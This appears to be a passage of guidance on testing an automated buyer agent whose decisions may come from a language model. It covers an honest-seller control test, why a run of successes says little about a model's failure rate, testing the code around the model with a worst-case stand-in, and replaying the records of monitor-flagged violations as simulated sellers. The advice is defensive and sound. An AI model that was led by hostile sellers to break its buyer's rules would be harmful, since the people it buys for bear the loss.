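A buyer that never paid anyone would pass several of these tests, so the plan also needs a test of an ordinary purchase. With only honest sellers, the buyer should award the order to the lowest valid bid, receive the boards and pay once.

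If a language model makes any of the decisions, one successful run is weak evidence, because the model may act differently next time. Even after 300 independent runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), and a persistent attacker could exploit that. The programmer should therefore test the surrounding code separately, replacing the model with a program that always gives the worst possible answer.

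After release, whenever the monitor reports a violation, the programmer can use its records to build a simulated seller that sends the recorded messages at the same intervals, and also test every new version of the buyer against it.
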